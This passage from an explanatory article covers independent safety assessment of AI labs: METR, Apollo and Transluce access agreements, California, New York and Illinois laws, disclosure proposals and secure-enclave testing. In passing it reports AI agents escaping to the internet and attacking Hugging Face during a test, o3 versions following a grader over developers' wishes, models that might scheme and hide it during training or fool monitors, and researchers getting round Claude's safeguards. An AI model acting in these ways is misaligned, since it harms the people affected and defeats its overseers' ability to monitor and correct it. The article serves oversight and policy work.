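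Sometimes only a few employees know about a problem. In May, for example, only one internal team had seen OpenAI's agents reach the internet. Suppose five of a company's 1,000 employees know about a problem. If assessors can talk freely to 20 employees chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them knows about it is about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). If they can talk to 200, the chance is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). OpenAI doesn't choose these people at random, so the chance could be higher if it picks the best-informed employees, or lower if it picks the most discreet.

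### Do the agreements keep the promise?

Critics say this isn't employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack and that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees properly. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back.

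OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. A pilot is a reasonable start, especially because an assessor who works with several companies could carry secrets between them, but Altman didn't describe a pilot in September. METR had proposed a broad survey of bad behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. METR does set its own priorities within the one training run it can examine.

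Mowshowitz makes the more important objection, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They will study models, tests and monitors, but not, for example, whether staff pause an activity when they can't explain a serious alert within 30 minutes, as OpenAI's August rules require. Transluce may come closest in 2027, when it plans to study how test results affect decisions to release a model.

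The agreements do fill one gap. When METR's researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, their agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. Apollo will now examine whether training rewards models for getting round their safeguards, and METR will look for bad behaviour in a large training run.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic has kept its pledge more fully. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with these assessors as they would with a colleague. The assessors cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, though Anthropic says it may share design details when the stakes justify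 it.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic seems to have conceded some of these terms during negotiations. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, and that Anthropic later became more open.

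Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside assessors. METR was the only assessor in the top tier when Anthropic announced the scheme, and the others have weaker terms. In the lowest tier, assessors answer narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a chapter of the August risk report in this tier. Assessors in the middle tier get more information and are free to publish, subject to redactions they can challenge.

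The embedded team also has to keep secrets from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. That protects Anthropic from leaks, but most of METR can't check the team's conclusions as a result.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank doesn't choose its regulator. Anthropic chose METR, which can only advise the company and publish. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR's November study doesn't show how well the new terms work, because Anthropic arranged it separately and earlier.

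### What the law adds

A company can withdraw a pledge or let an agreement expire, but it can't opt out of a law. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from models they use internally. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of these assessments every three months and report serious safety incidents. The office can't order a company to stop using a model, and the public has no right to see the summaries.

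The same law protects whistleblowers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. They can go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. An engineer in another department who notices something alarming may not qualify, and the protection doesn't extend to telling METR or a newspaper. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers was partly about contact with outsiders, which these provisions don't seem to cover.

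New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits from 2028. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the Illinois law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an audit of their compliance every year and publish a summary. Such audits are close to what Mowshowitz finds missing at OpenAI. But if companies can choose their auditors, they may prefer ones who are easy to satisfy.

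In late September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and says they agreed to independent evaluations. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

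| Route | Who receives the information | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| California's reports | The Office of Emergency Services | Publish anonymised summaries; the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation |
| California's whistleblower protection | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone with authority inside the company | Investigate; the employee can sue over retaliation |
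| New York's law, from 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours of a company identifying an incident | Publish annual reports; the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's audits, from 2028 | The auditor, with a summary for the public | Judge whether the company complied |
| White House accord | Assessors and the company | Advise; nobody can enforce the accord in court |

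None of these routes gives an outside assessor the power to stop a model. Employees and embedded assessors have the most information but no authority to decide, and the officials who can go to court will mostly see summaries the company wrote.

### Telling outsiders about internal models

California doesn't specify what a company's summary of internal use must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether they have tested a model's ability to consistently fool its monitors. It also proposes that they report which uses they forbid and who has access.

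Companies would give the public a short version and send sensitive details to regulators or to assessors bound by confidentiality agreements. They would report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure has risks. If a company reveals that it has moved much more computing power to internal research, rivals may speed up too. Attackers, or the models themselves, could also use details of safeguards to get round them. Giving the details only to regulators and assessors reduces both risks, but it leaves the public relying on people who can't fully explain their conclusions.

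The proposal also might not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking a test. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining the company's systems. A rule based on this definition would need to cover models under test as well, since they can do just as much damage if they escape.

MINT Research describes a proposal by Apollo to give assessors three levels of access to a model's training. At the first, assessors test versions of the model saved during training. At the second, they also see the training data and records of what the model did. At the third, they review how the company responded to warning signs. Apollo proposed this because a model might start scheming partway through training and learn to hide it before anyone tests the finished version.

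Apollo has tried the first level on versions of OpenAI's o3 model. After some extra training, an early version followed the automated grader rather than its developers' wishes in 40% of trials of one scenario, and a later version did so in 87%. This shows that behaviour can change a great deal during training, but it doesn't show how often a model learns to hide its behaviour. The November agreement gives Apollo parts of all three levels, including records of how OpenAI intervened in training.

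An outside assessor can run some checks on a company's model without either side revealing its secrets. In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without showing Google its questions or seeing the model's inner workings. Both sides approved the code in advance. The model then answered the questions inside a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Only AVERI could read the answers.

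The method worked, but AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and Google's own services helped to verify that the enclave was secure. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned about the method but nothing about the model. An enclave could let the NSA test a model against its classified benchmark without revealing the questions, but it can't show whether managers ignored a warning.

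### Has an assessor changed a decision?

Outside assessors have led companies to change their tests and safeguards. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it estimated the worst that somebody could do with them, and it says it changed its method as a result. It also says it fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards in the summer, although METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. Charnock and colleagues describe a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new flaws. They also describe government testers whose findings OpenAI and Anthropic used to strengthen their safeguards.

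Cases in which an assessor changed a decision to train, use or release a model are much harder to find. OpenAI says outside assessments have informed its release decisions, but the clearest example it gives is the change of method for gpt-oss. There seems to be no public case of a company delaying or cancelling a release because an embedded assessor objected, which is unsurprising because most of these arrangements are only weeks old. Outsiders did set off a shutdown in June, after Amazon's researchers got round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. But the shutdown came only after Amazon's chief executive had told officials who could force Anthropic to act.

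Before an assessor reports, a company could write down what it plans to do, and later publish both the plan and its final decision. This would make the assessor's effect easier to measure, but it would miss part of that effect, because staff who know an assessor is coming may fix problems beforehand.
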